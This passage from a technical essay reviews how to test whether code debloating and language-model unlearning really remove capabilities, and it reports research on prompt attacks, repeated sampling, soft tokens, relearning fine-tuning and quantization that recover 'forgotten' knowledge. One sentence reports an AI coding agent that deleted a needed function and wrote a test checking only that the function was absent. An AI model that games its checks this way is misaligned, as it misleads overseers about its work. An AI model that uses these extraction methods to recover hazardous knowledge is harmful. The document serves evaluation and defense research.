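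Brown and colleagues therefore built another testing tool, DIFFER, which gives the original and the stripped program the same inputs. The outputs should match for features the user wants to keep and differ for those marked for removal. Of the 90 stripped programs DIFFER tested, 25 had errors or crashed, and another 39 still contained features marked for removal. The remaining 26 passed, which is 13% of all attempts to strip a program. The two tools that strip unused library code produced 20 of these, and the other eight tools produced six, a success rate below 4%. DIFFER can't try every input, so these passes hold only for the inputs it sampled.

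Deleting code can also leave a gap that makes the program behave dangerously. Brown and colleagues recommend filling such gaps with replacement code, such as an error message where a feature used to be, but they found only one tool that could do this. *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reduced the compression program gzip to a version that should only decompress files, but left some of the compression code behind. When a user asks this version to compress a file, it deletes the original and writes no compressed copy. A test that checks only whether compression still works would count this as a successful removal.

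Bilal and colleagues also measured the two kinds of error directly. Two people independently stripped 11 programs by hand, and their closely matching results were the standard for judging eight tools. Tools that relied on test runs deleted up to 94% of the lines that should have stayed, often because no test had triggered the error-handling code. One such tool removed a safety check from the file-deletion program rm, and when the tool then ran its tests, the damaged program deleted a system folder. The three static tools rarely removed anything necessary, but on average they kept 77% of the functions that should have gone, so neither kind of tool is good enough for someone who wants proof of removal.

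In Java programs, deleting one function can cause another to run in its place. Suppose that `Backup` in the sales program is a special kind of `Job`, which has its own general `run` function. If a tool deletes `Backup.run`, Java will use the general version without reporting an error. *A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools* (Klauke, Ponta and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of silent change in four of the seven faulty programs produced by the tool ProGuard, while the other three crashed. All three tools in the evaluation also deleted necessary classes that the program loads by name at run time. An analysis that misses this kind of loading can therefore lead a tool to delete necessary code or an auditor to overlook a remaining path to the capability.

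### Why a smaller count can mislead

Debloating researchers often measure security by counting *gadgets*, short sequences of machine instructions that an attacker could reuse, on the assumption that a stripped program with fewer gadgets is safer. *Is Less Really More?* (Brown and Pande, 2019) tested this assumption in 21 debloating scenarios. The total fell in every one, but about a third or more of the remaining gadgets were not in the original program. In 12 scenarios, most of the remaining gadgets were new. The count for the archiving program tar fell by 84%, but 57% of the remaining gadgets were new.

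The new gadgets appear because a compiler translates source code into machine instructions and rearranges them for speed. When a developer deletes some lines, the compiler may arrange the surrounding code differently. A count compares only the sizes of the old and new sets, so it can't show that many of the gadgets have changed. In four scenarios, the new set supported a wider range of operations than the old one, even though it was smaller. Brown and Pande proposed measuring how useful the gadgets are rather than counting them. When Brown and colleagues later applied measures of this kind to their ten tools, they found little overall improvement in security.

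### Deletion by AI coding agents

AI agents now do some of this deletion work, and their developers also have to check it. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put obsolete code back into current versions of 34 Python projects, creating 200 tasks in which the old code made previously successful tests fail. They judged each agent by whether all the tests passed afterwards and how many of the obsolete lines it deleted. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed all the tests in 23% of tasks and deleted 76% of the obsolete lines on average.

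Pass rates can hide differences in how much obsolete code a model deletes. On a smaller set of 40 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol passed all the tests 15% of the time, whether the instructions asked it to remove obsolete code or just to repair the program. But it deleted only 37% of the obsolete lines with the general repair instruction, compared with about 70% when asked to clean up. In another task, the model Kimi K3 deleted a function that the program still needed, then wrote its own test, which checked only that the function was absent. That test passed, but the program no longer worked properly.

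Models often find the right file to edit but don't delete enough of the code in it. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) reports that models edited the correct file for more than 92% of the lines they should have deleted, but removed the exact line in only 45% to 52% of cases.

*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that the delivery company DoorDash uses to remove old feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a program on or off. The system searches the code for every reference to a flag. After the edit, the program must build correctly and pass its tests, and the tests must run at least 95% of the changed lines. These checks are sensible safeguards against breaking the program, but they are weaker evidence of removal, because a text search can miss a name that the program assembles at run time, and the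 coverage figure doesn't reveal a second copy of the feature elsewhere.

### What carries over to neural networks

Call-graph analysis is useful for the software around a model. An assistant has entry points, such as its chat window and API, and a list of tools it may call. The model chooses a tool while the system is running, much as `runJobs` chooses a version of `run`, so a cautious auditor would draw an arrow from the model to every tool its permissions allow, then follow the calls from there. If one of those tools can run code the model writes, the auditor must include everything such code could reach.

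A language model has no separate virology function to delete or look for. The program that runs the model consists mainly of instructions for multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. Unlearning changes the numbers but not the instructions, so the call graph stays the same. Test coverage is just as uninformative, because almost any prompt to a standard language model passes through every layer. After a single question about cookery, a coverage tool could report that nearly all the code had run, even though nobody had asked about viruses.

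## Tests that ask the model in other ways

Most of the evidence about a language model's knowledge comes from questioning it. TOFU and WMDP use one fixed form for each question. A tester can also reword the question, surround it with other text, translate it or ask it a hundred times, without changing the model's weights. Any customer with chat access can do the same, so a removal claim has to withstand these methods first.

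### High forget quality beside high attack success

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) compared TOFU's standard test with a set of attacks on the same models. The researchers work at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, and Microsoft Research presented the study in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026).

One study fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on questions and answers about all 200 invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, then applied six unlearning methods to copies of it. Four of the methods change the weights. These are NPO, SimNPO (a simplified NPO), RMU, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. The other two, SPUL and ICUL, leave the weights unchanged. SPUL places a few trained vectors before each question, while ICUL adds worked examples to the prompt, including a wrong answer to the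 question.

| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Average attack success, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | Not attacked |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | Not attacked |

SPUL and ICUL pass the 0.05 threshold for forget quality with two authors to forget but clearly fail with 20, where the test is more sensitive. Gupta and colleagues attacked only the other four methods, and only on the two-author set, where a high forget quality is easiest to achieve.

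A second language model wrote the attack prompts and reworded those that failed. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. With 40 questions and eight suites of attacks, each method produced 320 scored replies.

Prompts that claimed authority or imitated system instructions did best overall, working 82.5% to 90% of the time. Role-play worked 75% to 87.5% of the time, and hypothetical framing 77.5% to 85%. Asking the model to finish a partly written text worked 95% of the time on RMU but at most 77.5% on the others. Structured reasoning prompts worked 60% to 82.5% of the time. Multiple-choice versions worked only 45% to 70% of the time, so a tester who used only WMDP's format would have seen the least leakage.

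The direct suite, which comes closest to simply asking the question, succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, so clever framing added little. Much of the gap between forget quality and attack success probably arises because forget quality compares the probabilities that two models give to prepared answers, whereas attack success depends on what a model writes.

### What counted as a leak

The attack success rates also depend on the judge. One of the researchers read ten replies without seeing their scores and agreed with the judge's verdict on seven. In one disagreement, the judge gave 0.739 to a SimNPO reply that said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the right answer is a florist and a game developer. In another, it gave 0.213 to an RMU reply that wrongly described a novelist as an expert on computer programming. In the third, it missed a correct disclosure, which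 it scored 0.190. Ten replies are a small sample, but all three from RMU scored between 0.189 and 0.214, so a slightly different threshold might change RMU's 84.3% a good deal.

Across all 1,280 replies, the judge's scores correlated strongly (0.924) with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a reply matches the words and word order of the reference answer. Gupta and colleagues take this as support for the judge. But in *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) advise against scoring TOFU replies by word overlap, because the answers are full sentences in which only a few words contain the secret. For example, the reply about the architect and the journalist repeats most of the words in the correct sentence.

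Some of the leaks are unlikely to be guesses. The AltPO model reproduced a sentence about a literary prize word for word, and the NPO model did the same with a 27-word sentence on how an author's parents had influenced his style. The prompts contained the questions but not the answers. Other leaks are weaker evidence. In the paper's leading example, the SimNPO model names Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Al-Kuwaiti, which a model that had never read about him could guess. Gupta and colleagues report no attack success rate for a never-exposed model, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the leaks were guesses or the result of lenient judging.

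Asking in other languages produced few leaks. The 40 questions, translated into German, Spanish, French, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, produced 33 leaks in 1,116 tests, or 2.95%. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. This test was weaker than the attacks in English because it used plain translations and no second model reworked the failed questions. It also counted a leak only when ROUGE-L exceeded 0.3, which would miss a correct answer in another script unless someone translated it first. Each of the four methods had exactly four leaks in 40 German questions, so these leaks may have more to do with the questions than with what each method left behind.

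### Filler text that revived one method

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods with cruder changes to WMDP's biology questions. Some variants rewrote a question as a conversation or a poem, translated it, or removed or replaced its technical terms. Others began with solved examples, or with irrelevant filler text in English, Latin or Hindi.

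The original model, Zephyr-7B, answered 66.5% of the questions correctly. After unlearning with a method called ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), it answered about 30% correctly. With Hindi filler text in front of the questions, the ELM model's accuracy rose to 57.3%, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Jang and colleagues leave open why Hindi worked so well. Irrelevant filler can't teach a model biology, so the recovery is strong evidence that ELM had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

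The other seven methods, including RMU and TAR (which was designed to resist later tampering), showed no comparable recovery, but the results for these two call for caution. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers were in the required format, a single letter, and the testers scored the rest at 25%, the level expected from chance. About 40% of the valid answers were correct, although the model may have given valid answers mainly to the easier questions. The TAR model did worse than the original model on a general exam, so some of its resistance may come from broader damage.

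### Asking the same question many times

Most unlearning benchmarks use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always outputs the most probable next word piece and so gives the same answer every time. Deployed chatbots usually sample each word piece instead, so their answers vary. If a model leaks a forgotten fact in 2% of its sampled answers, a tester who draws one answer will miss the leak 98% of the time. The probability of seeing at least one leak rises to just over 50% with 35 independent answers and to about 87% with 100 (1 − 0.98^100).

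Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with *leak@k*, the expected score of the most revealing of k answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)].

S_j is the score of the j-th answer, between 0 and 1. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, leak@k is the probability of at least one leak in k tries. To estimate it, the researchers draw n = 200 answers to each question and average over every possible batch of k. When c of the n answers leak, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For example, if n were 10 and one answer leaked, half of all batches of five would contain it, so the estimate of leak@5 would be 0.5.

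The average leak rate doesn't determine leak@k. If each of 50 questions leaks 2% of the time, leak@100 is 0.87. If one question always leaks and the other 49 never do, the average is again 2%, but leak@100 is only 0.02. Researchers therefore have to measure how leakage grows with k. On TOFU, with 20 authors to forget, the results included these:

| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
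| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| LoUK (another unlearning method) | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| Never-exposed model | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| RULE (the researchers' own method) | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

LoUK's leakage rises from 5% with a single sample to 60% with repeated sampling, which shows how misleading one sample can be. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an "illusion" of forgetting, but their results for a model that was never exposed to the 20 authors weaken that conclusion. With 128 tries, that model still gave an answer that the scoring program accepted for 62% of the questions, compared with 88% for the original model and 74% for the NPO model. By this measure, NPO eliminated about half of the difference that exposure had made.

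One of their news questions asks which bus route will replace route 666. The answer is 669, and three unlearned models each produced it within 64 tries. So did the never-exposed model, presumably by guessing a number close to 666. The scoring program can also compare each try with the correct answer. An attacker can't, and so learns little from a list of different route numbers. Extra tries are much more useful to someone who can test each answer, for example by running code the model has written.

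Multiple-choice questions make guessing easier still. A model that picks among four letters at random will be right at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. For RMU on WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues also had a language model judge written answers, because a model can reveal hazardous knowledge in its explanation even when it picks the wrong letter. Leakage again grew with the number of samples, even though RMU had withstood all the rewording in the study by Jang and colleagues. Reisizadeh and colleagues had no model never trained on the hazardous material to compare against, so it is unclear how much of this growth came from guessing.

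Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. On TOFU, it hardly grew as more answers were sampled when the model could sample only from the most likely tokens. A provider can enforce this setting on its own servers, but anyone who has the weights can change it.

RULE repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. Its leak@128 of 0.041 is impressive as a safeguard, but it is far below the 0.622 of a model that never knew the authors, so RULE has not reproduced that model's behaviour. It may have taught the model to avoid particular answers. The training also used the forget-set questions themselves, so results could differ on other questions.

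### When the prompt supplies the answer

A prompt can also give the model the answer. Normally, a model converts each word piece of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. Someone with access to the model's internals can instead feed in vectors of their own choosing, called *soft tokens*. An attacker adds a few soft tokens to a question and adjusts their numbers step by step until the model writes a chosen answer. The attacker has to know that answer beforehand, because each adjustment is meant to make it more likely.

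Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, counted how many soft tokens it took to elicit answers about the fictional authors in TOFU. Llama 2 needed 2.95 on average after training on those authors, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning with seven different methods. A copy that had never seen those authors needed 3.07. None of the differences was statistically significant, though the averages are noisy and could hide a small real difference. A second experiment showed that soft tokens can elicit text a model never learned. A single soft token could make a model write 150 random characters, and ten could make it write more than 400.

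One soft token for a model of this size consists of 4,096 numbers, which is more than enough to encode a short text. Someone who already had a recipe for a virus could therefore use a soft-token attack to make a model recite it, even if the model had never read any biology. So a successful soft-token attack is not evidence that a model retained knowledge.

Prompts made of ordinary word pieces hold less information, but still a lot. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier attack that reached nearly 55% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by putting 100 optimised word pieces before each one. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each word piece can hold about 15 bits, so the prompt can hold about 1,500. The answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits, so the answers to 55% of the 1,300 questions take about 1,430.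 In principle, the prompt could hold every answer the model got right.

That calculation concerns only capacity. The attackers had optimised their prompt on fewer than ten questions, so the other answers could have entered it only through the original model, whose internal activations also guided the search. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small model on the biology questions until it had memorised them, used it to optimise a prompt on seven of the questions, and gave the prompt to the ordinary version of the same model. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have transferred answers, as the researchers believe, or helped the model use knowledge of biology it already had. Either way, an optimised prompt can raise a score by about 14 points even in a model that has not undergone unlearning.

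The objection hardly affects the Hindi filler, because picking the best of about ten prompt variants adds about 3 bits of information, while the ELM model gained roughly 350 correct answers.

### Controls for a prompt test

A tester can check whether an attack has uncovered retained knowledge by running the same search, with the same budget, on a model that was never exposed to that knowledge. Only the points the tested model scores above this baseline, such as NPO's 12, are evidence of retention.

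If no such model is available, the tester can at least keep the test answers out of the search for an attack. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues optimised suffixes (text added after a question) on some questions and tested them on others. In their strictest setting, the two sets of questions covered different unlearning targets, so the suffixes were unlikely to contain the facts they were meant to bring out. The suffixes still worked better than attacks written in advance. The team report recovering knowledge in 55.2% of questions without access to the unlearned model, but their suffixes raised scores by at most about 15 points, so most of that knowledge could be recovered without any attack.

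Chen and colleagues' use of random strings suggests another control, which is to put the same effort into extracting false answers. If an attack makes the model name the wrong virus as easily as the right one, the attack is probably supplying the answers.

Feng and colleagues recommend tests that put as little information as possible into the model. One such test finds the shortest ordinary prompt that makes a model reproduce a given passage, then divides the passage's length by the prompt's. If 10 word pieces produce a passage of 100, the prompt is too short to have spelled out the passage, so the model must have supplied much of it. Its inventors applied the test to a model that was supposed to have forgotten the Harry Potter books and found the ratio unchanged. Some passages are predictable for any model, so the test also needs a comparison.

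*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests unlearning with indirect questions. A model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano, for example, may still know that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. The method asks an unlearned model about related facts, keeps those it affirms with enough confidence, and has a stronger language model judge whether they imply the forgotten one. The paper reports that standard tests overestimate unlearning. But a model that had learned about the crater and never read that Mount Fuji is a volcano would fail this test too. The method measures what someone can still work out with the model's help, which may be what worries a laboratory most, but it doesn't show that the forgotten fact itself survived.

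One successful prompt attack refutes a claim of removal if it passes the appropriate control. A failed attack is much weaker evidence for the claim. If 149 independent samples contain no leak, a tester can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below 2% for that question, wording and sampling setting. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples. These limits don't cover untested prompts, which may include a trigger known only to the person who planted it. ELM would have looked much more robust if Jang and colleagues had left out Hindi. RMU withstood all their variants, but in other experiments it lost most of its effect after brief fine-tuning.

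## Relearning experiments

In an experiment cited by Feng and colleagues, Jakub Łucki and colleagues reversed almost all of the effect of RMU, an unlearning method, by fine-tuning the unlearned model on five harmless examples from the retain set. RMU had lowered the model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and the fine-tuning raised it to 62.4%.

Relearning experiments train a model on material that lacks a fact and test whether the fact comes back. If it does, it must still have been in the weights. Five harmless examples, for instance, can't contain the answers to about 1,300 questions on hazardous biology. This inference fails if the training teaches the answers, either directly or through a pattern that the training and test questions share. Researchers worked out the main designs in 2024 and 2025.

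### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment that avoids direct teaching. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Unlearning has removed it if the weights would have come out the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the right answer been 1949. In symbols,

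I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where θ is the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure and Y the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can retrain a model in a world where the organisation has a different founding date, so Deeb and Roger estimate the quantity indirectly:

1. They collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events.
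2. They split the facts at random into five groups of 157.
3. They apply unlearning to all five groups, written as plain text.
4. They fine-tune the unlearned model on four of the groups, now written as multiple-choice questions with the right answers.
5. They test the model on the fifth group.

If unlearning had only taught the model to withhold facts of this kind, training on four groups should stop the withholding and bring back the answers to the fifth as well, whereas if unlearning had erased the facts, training on the other four groups would not bring back those answers.

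Deeb and Roger tried RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They measured recovery as the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts the model had learned in its main training, recovery was at least 88% for every method that left other knowledge largely intact.

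This ratio somewhat overstates the recovery because it counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model scores 64%, a recovery of 88% means a score of about 56%, but a model that guessed every answer would still show a recovery of 39%. The unlearned model has regained about 80% of the original's advantage over the guessing rate of 25%. Most of the knowledge survived by either measure. It survived even when Deeb and Roger ran RMU so aggressively that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%.

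Deeb and Roger also checked that the test detects hidden knowledge. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the birthdays to 35%, but retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. They acknowledge that the test might still miss hidden knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because recovering one fact would not recover the others.

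Facts taught by fine-tuning were easier to remove. With invented birthdays and ordinary unlearning, recovery was below 35% for two of the three methods, not far above guessing. TOFU also teaches its facts by fine-tuning, so an unlearning method that does well on it may fail on knowledge from a model's main training.

### Recovery from loosely related text

An attacker who has none of the forgotten material can still fine-tune a model on public text, such as encyclopedia articles. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) chose 15 of WMDP's questions, found public articles on related subjects, and had a GPT model turn the articles into paragraphs of general knowledge that answered none of the test questions. They fine-tuned unlearned models on these paragraphs. GPT-4 graded, on a scale of 1 to 10, the models' written answers to 70 questions. The original Zephyr-7B averaged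 5.92. The average fell to 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and rose to 6.2 after relearning.

These grades are weaker evidence than they seem. GPT-4 graded the replies for relevance, and it gave an 8 to one in which the original model declined to engineer a virus but offered some general information. The unlearned model's answer to the same question was garbled, so fine-tuning on clear prose about biology might have raised its grade partly by making its English readable again.

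Hu and colleagues had a model memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, applied unlearning, and then fine-tuned it on general facts about the main characters. They gave it the first half of 80-word passages and compared its continuations with the book, using a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.84 before unlearning, 0.03 after unlearning with negative preference optimisation (NPO), and 0.72 after relearning. Facts about the characters don't determine the next 40 words of a passage, so the wording must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

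A smaller experiment suggests how this happens. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then used unlearning until it never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on the same lists, cut off at "Anthony". The model began to write "Mark" after "Anthony" again, although "Mark" appeared nowhere in the new training text. It produced the pair in every test when the original data had repeated the pair seven times, but in none when the pair had occurred only once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had left the link between them in place. Fine-tuning on gibberish brought the pair back in 9% of tests, and fine-tuning on lists of women's names did so in 20%, so related text works better but isn't necessary.

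### Fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of prompting

Customers of a closed model can't change its weights, so a developer might think relearning tests irrelevant. But there are far too many prompts to try, and fine-tuning may indicate what an untried prompt could bring out. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this idea on 65 models that had undergone unlearning of hazardous biology. They used five prompt attacks and six attacks that change the weights or activations. Their fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The table gives WMDP biology accuracy for the original model and four of the eight unlearning methods:

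| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting pushes the activations for hazardous text away from their original values. The best prompt attack gained two points against it, while the best attack on the model itself gained 40, so a tester who used only prompts would have judged it a success. TAR resisted both kinds of attack, but it scored 0.12 on a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the original model, and Che and colleagues found that it often had trouble writing fluently.

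The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also did at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 models, and the five exceptions were all variants of one base model. A developer can therefore treat fine-tuning as a cautious, but not guaranteed, estimate of what prompting might reach.

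These results need more careful interpretation as evidence of what remained in the weights. The training text for some attacks came from WMDP's own forget set, and Che and colleagues did not attack a model that had never been exposed to the material for comparison. Their most persuasive evidence that knowledge remained is that a single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, since one step is very unlikely to teach a model that much biology.

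### When the test itself teaches

Feng and colleagues showed that a relearning test can raise a model's score even when there is no hidden knowledge to recover. They wrote multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on some of the questions. The model then did significantly better on questions about different authors, whom it could not have remembered from its original training. The questions must share some pattern that the model learned, perhaps that the right option tends to be the more detailed one.

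To answer the objection, the tester therefore has to choose separate facts for training and testing and also show that they are independent, by running the same training on a model that was never exposed to any of them. Deeb and Roger did this for their invented birthdays, and the never-exposed model scored at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. They couldn't do it for historical dates, because every version of Llama 3 has been exposed to twentieth-century history. But shared patterns that add only a few points would not explain a return to nearly the original score.

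Image classifiers are small enough to retrain, so researchers can run the full comparison on them. In 2025, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, had a classifier forget 500 untypical photographs of airplanes. A classifier retrained without those photographs recognised about half of them, because it had seen other airplanes. Several unlearning methods also reduced accuracy to around half. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the retained photographs alone. Accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100% for many of the unlearned models and stayed at 50% for the retrained one. Both kinds of model had received the same further training, so the difference must come from the earlier exposure. (Researchers also retune models purged of backdoors, to see whether the hidden behaviour returns.)

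Feng and colleagues' second objection is to the scoring. An evaluator can score a multiple-choice question by the letter the model prefers or by the probabilities it gives to the full text of each option. Fine-tuning restored the original accuracy on letters but not on text, particularly after NPO. Hu and colleagues similarly found that relearning after RMU restored multiple-choice answers but not sentence completions. A recovery of 88% on four-option questions may therefore overstate how much a user could get the model to write. Feng and colleagues also want testers to publish an "injection budget", a cap on the information that a test may add.

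### Separating residue from new learning

Suppose the company with the unlearned virology model also has a never-exposed model, trained the same way on the same data without the virology. A tester collects 800 unrelated virology facts, fine-tunes three models on 600 of them, and tests each model on the other 200. The numbers here are invented.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
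|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 71% |
| Unlearned | 25% | 61% |
| Never-exposed | 30% | 37% |

Only part of the unlearned model's 36-point gain is evidence of surviving knowledge. The first 5 points bring it up to the 30% that a model never exposed to virology scores using general biology. The next 7 match what the never-exposed model gained, presumably from the questions' format and any patterns they share. The remaining 24 points are *residue*, the part that only earlier exposure can explain.

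To express residue as a share of what the original model knew, let O, U and N be the three accuracies after training, for the original, unlearned and never-exposed models:

(U − N) / (O − N) = (61 − 37) / (71 − 37) ≈ 71%.

Deeb and Roger's ratio would be 61/71, or 86%. By the same ratio, the never-exposed model would have "recovered" 52% of knowledge it never had. The 71% is a minimum, because a different kind of training might bring back more.

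With 200 test questions, the 24-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so there is clearly some residue. Showing that there is none would be harder. If the unlearned model had finished at 39%, its 2-point lead could easily have been due to chance, but the true lead could also have been several points larger. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,500 test questions, more than WMDP contains.

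The tester can use the same two models to compare how much training each needs to reach the capability. For language models, the never-exposed baseline is usually a model trained on filtered data.

### Recovery by rounding the weights

Another answer to the objection is to recover knowledge without any training. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model needs less memory. A 16-bit weight can take up to 65,536 values, but a 4-bit weight only 16. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that models unlearned with methods meant to preserve usefulness kept, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

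This is probably because unlearning often changes each weight only slightly. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, rounding turns both into 0.3. If this happens to most weights, the rounded model is almost the same as a rounded copy of the original. *Pruning*, which sets the smallest weights to zero, can also erase such changes.

Simple rounding uses only the weights, so it can't add information about virology to the model. In Deeb and Roger's notation, if Q is the rounding, then I(Q(U(θ)); Y) can't exceed I(U(θ); Y). Any answer that rounding brings back was already in the unlearned weights. Some quantization methods adjust the rounding to sample text, which leaves a slight possibility that the test itself adds information. A careful tester would also round a model that was never exposed to virology, to check whether its score changes too.

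If rounding a model's weights brings the knowledge back, that is excellent evidence that it was never removed. If it doesn't, a tester learns little, because an unlearning method that moved the weights further would survive rounding even if the knowledge were still there. Retraining on independent facts is a more thorough search and measures how much knowledge remains, but it requires facts that really are independent. It also doesn't work for a broad skill such as programming, which, as Deeb and Roger point out, is hard to divide into unrelated pieces. Rounding can be used for such skills because it works with any test of the skill. Developers also have a practical reason to test rounding, since many of them distribute quantized copies, which may regain the knowledge even if the full-precision model passed its tests.

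### Recovering a class without any data

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, September 2026) introduced a relearning test for image classifiers that uses no images. The tester needs only the unlearned model and the name of the forgotten class.

A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, its *features*, and a final layer converts these into a score for each class. Dehghani and colleagues skip the image and feed random features into the final layer. They keep the layer's label for the features it classifies most confidently. They assign the forgotten class to the features it classifies least confidently, which probably lie near the boundaries between classes. They then retrain only the final layer on both sets and test it on real photographs.

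The method can work even though the random features don't resemble any photograph. Training moves the forgotten class's weights roughly towards m, the average of the relabelled features. For a real photograph with features z, the score for that class then changes by roughly a positive multiple of m·z, so it rises whenever m and z point in broadly the same direction. Dehghani and colleagues prove a more careful version of this for a single training step.

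Success shows that the earlier layers can still separate the forgotten class from the others, but a model that never saw the class might also do this. For example, a classifier that has learned about horses and stripes might separate zebras from other animals quite well. Dehghani and colleagues give each model a relearning score, which rewards recovery of the forgotten class and penalises damage to the rest, and subtract the score of a model retrained without that class. On three image datasets and three network architectures, they found substantial recovery for several unlearning methods, but only some of these recovered more than the retrained model. Without this comparison, a tester would have mistaken the other models' ordinary ability to learn for leftover knowledge.

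### New methods that claim to resist relearning

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why relearning is so easy. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along the rest. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly shifts activations along the few dominant directions, and that fine-tuning quickly shifts them back. In their simplified model, T training steps reverse a fraction of about 1 − exp(−cσ²T) of the change along a direction, where σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If a minor direction has a hundredth of the variance of a dominant one, training that reverses 99% of the change along the dominant direction reverses less than 5% of the change along the minor one.

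Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore leaves the dominant directions out of the forget loss. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, on which the original model scored 57.6%. In the table, MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and CIR filters the dominant directions out of each training step.

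| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU (originally 65.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The combination improves greatly on RMU and hardly affects general knowledge. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, since MLP Breaking with MCU alone still returned to 52.0%. Xiao and colleagues did not test the combination against quantization or adversarial prompts. Without a comparison model that was never exposed to the material, it is also unclear how much of the final 31.6% reflects knowledge that was never removed.

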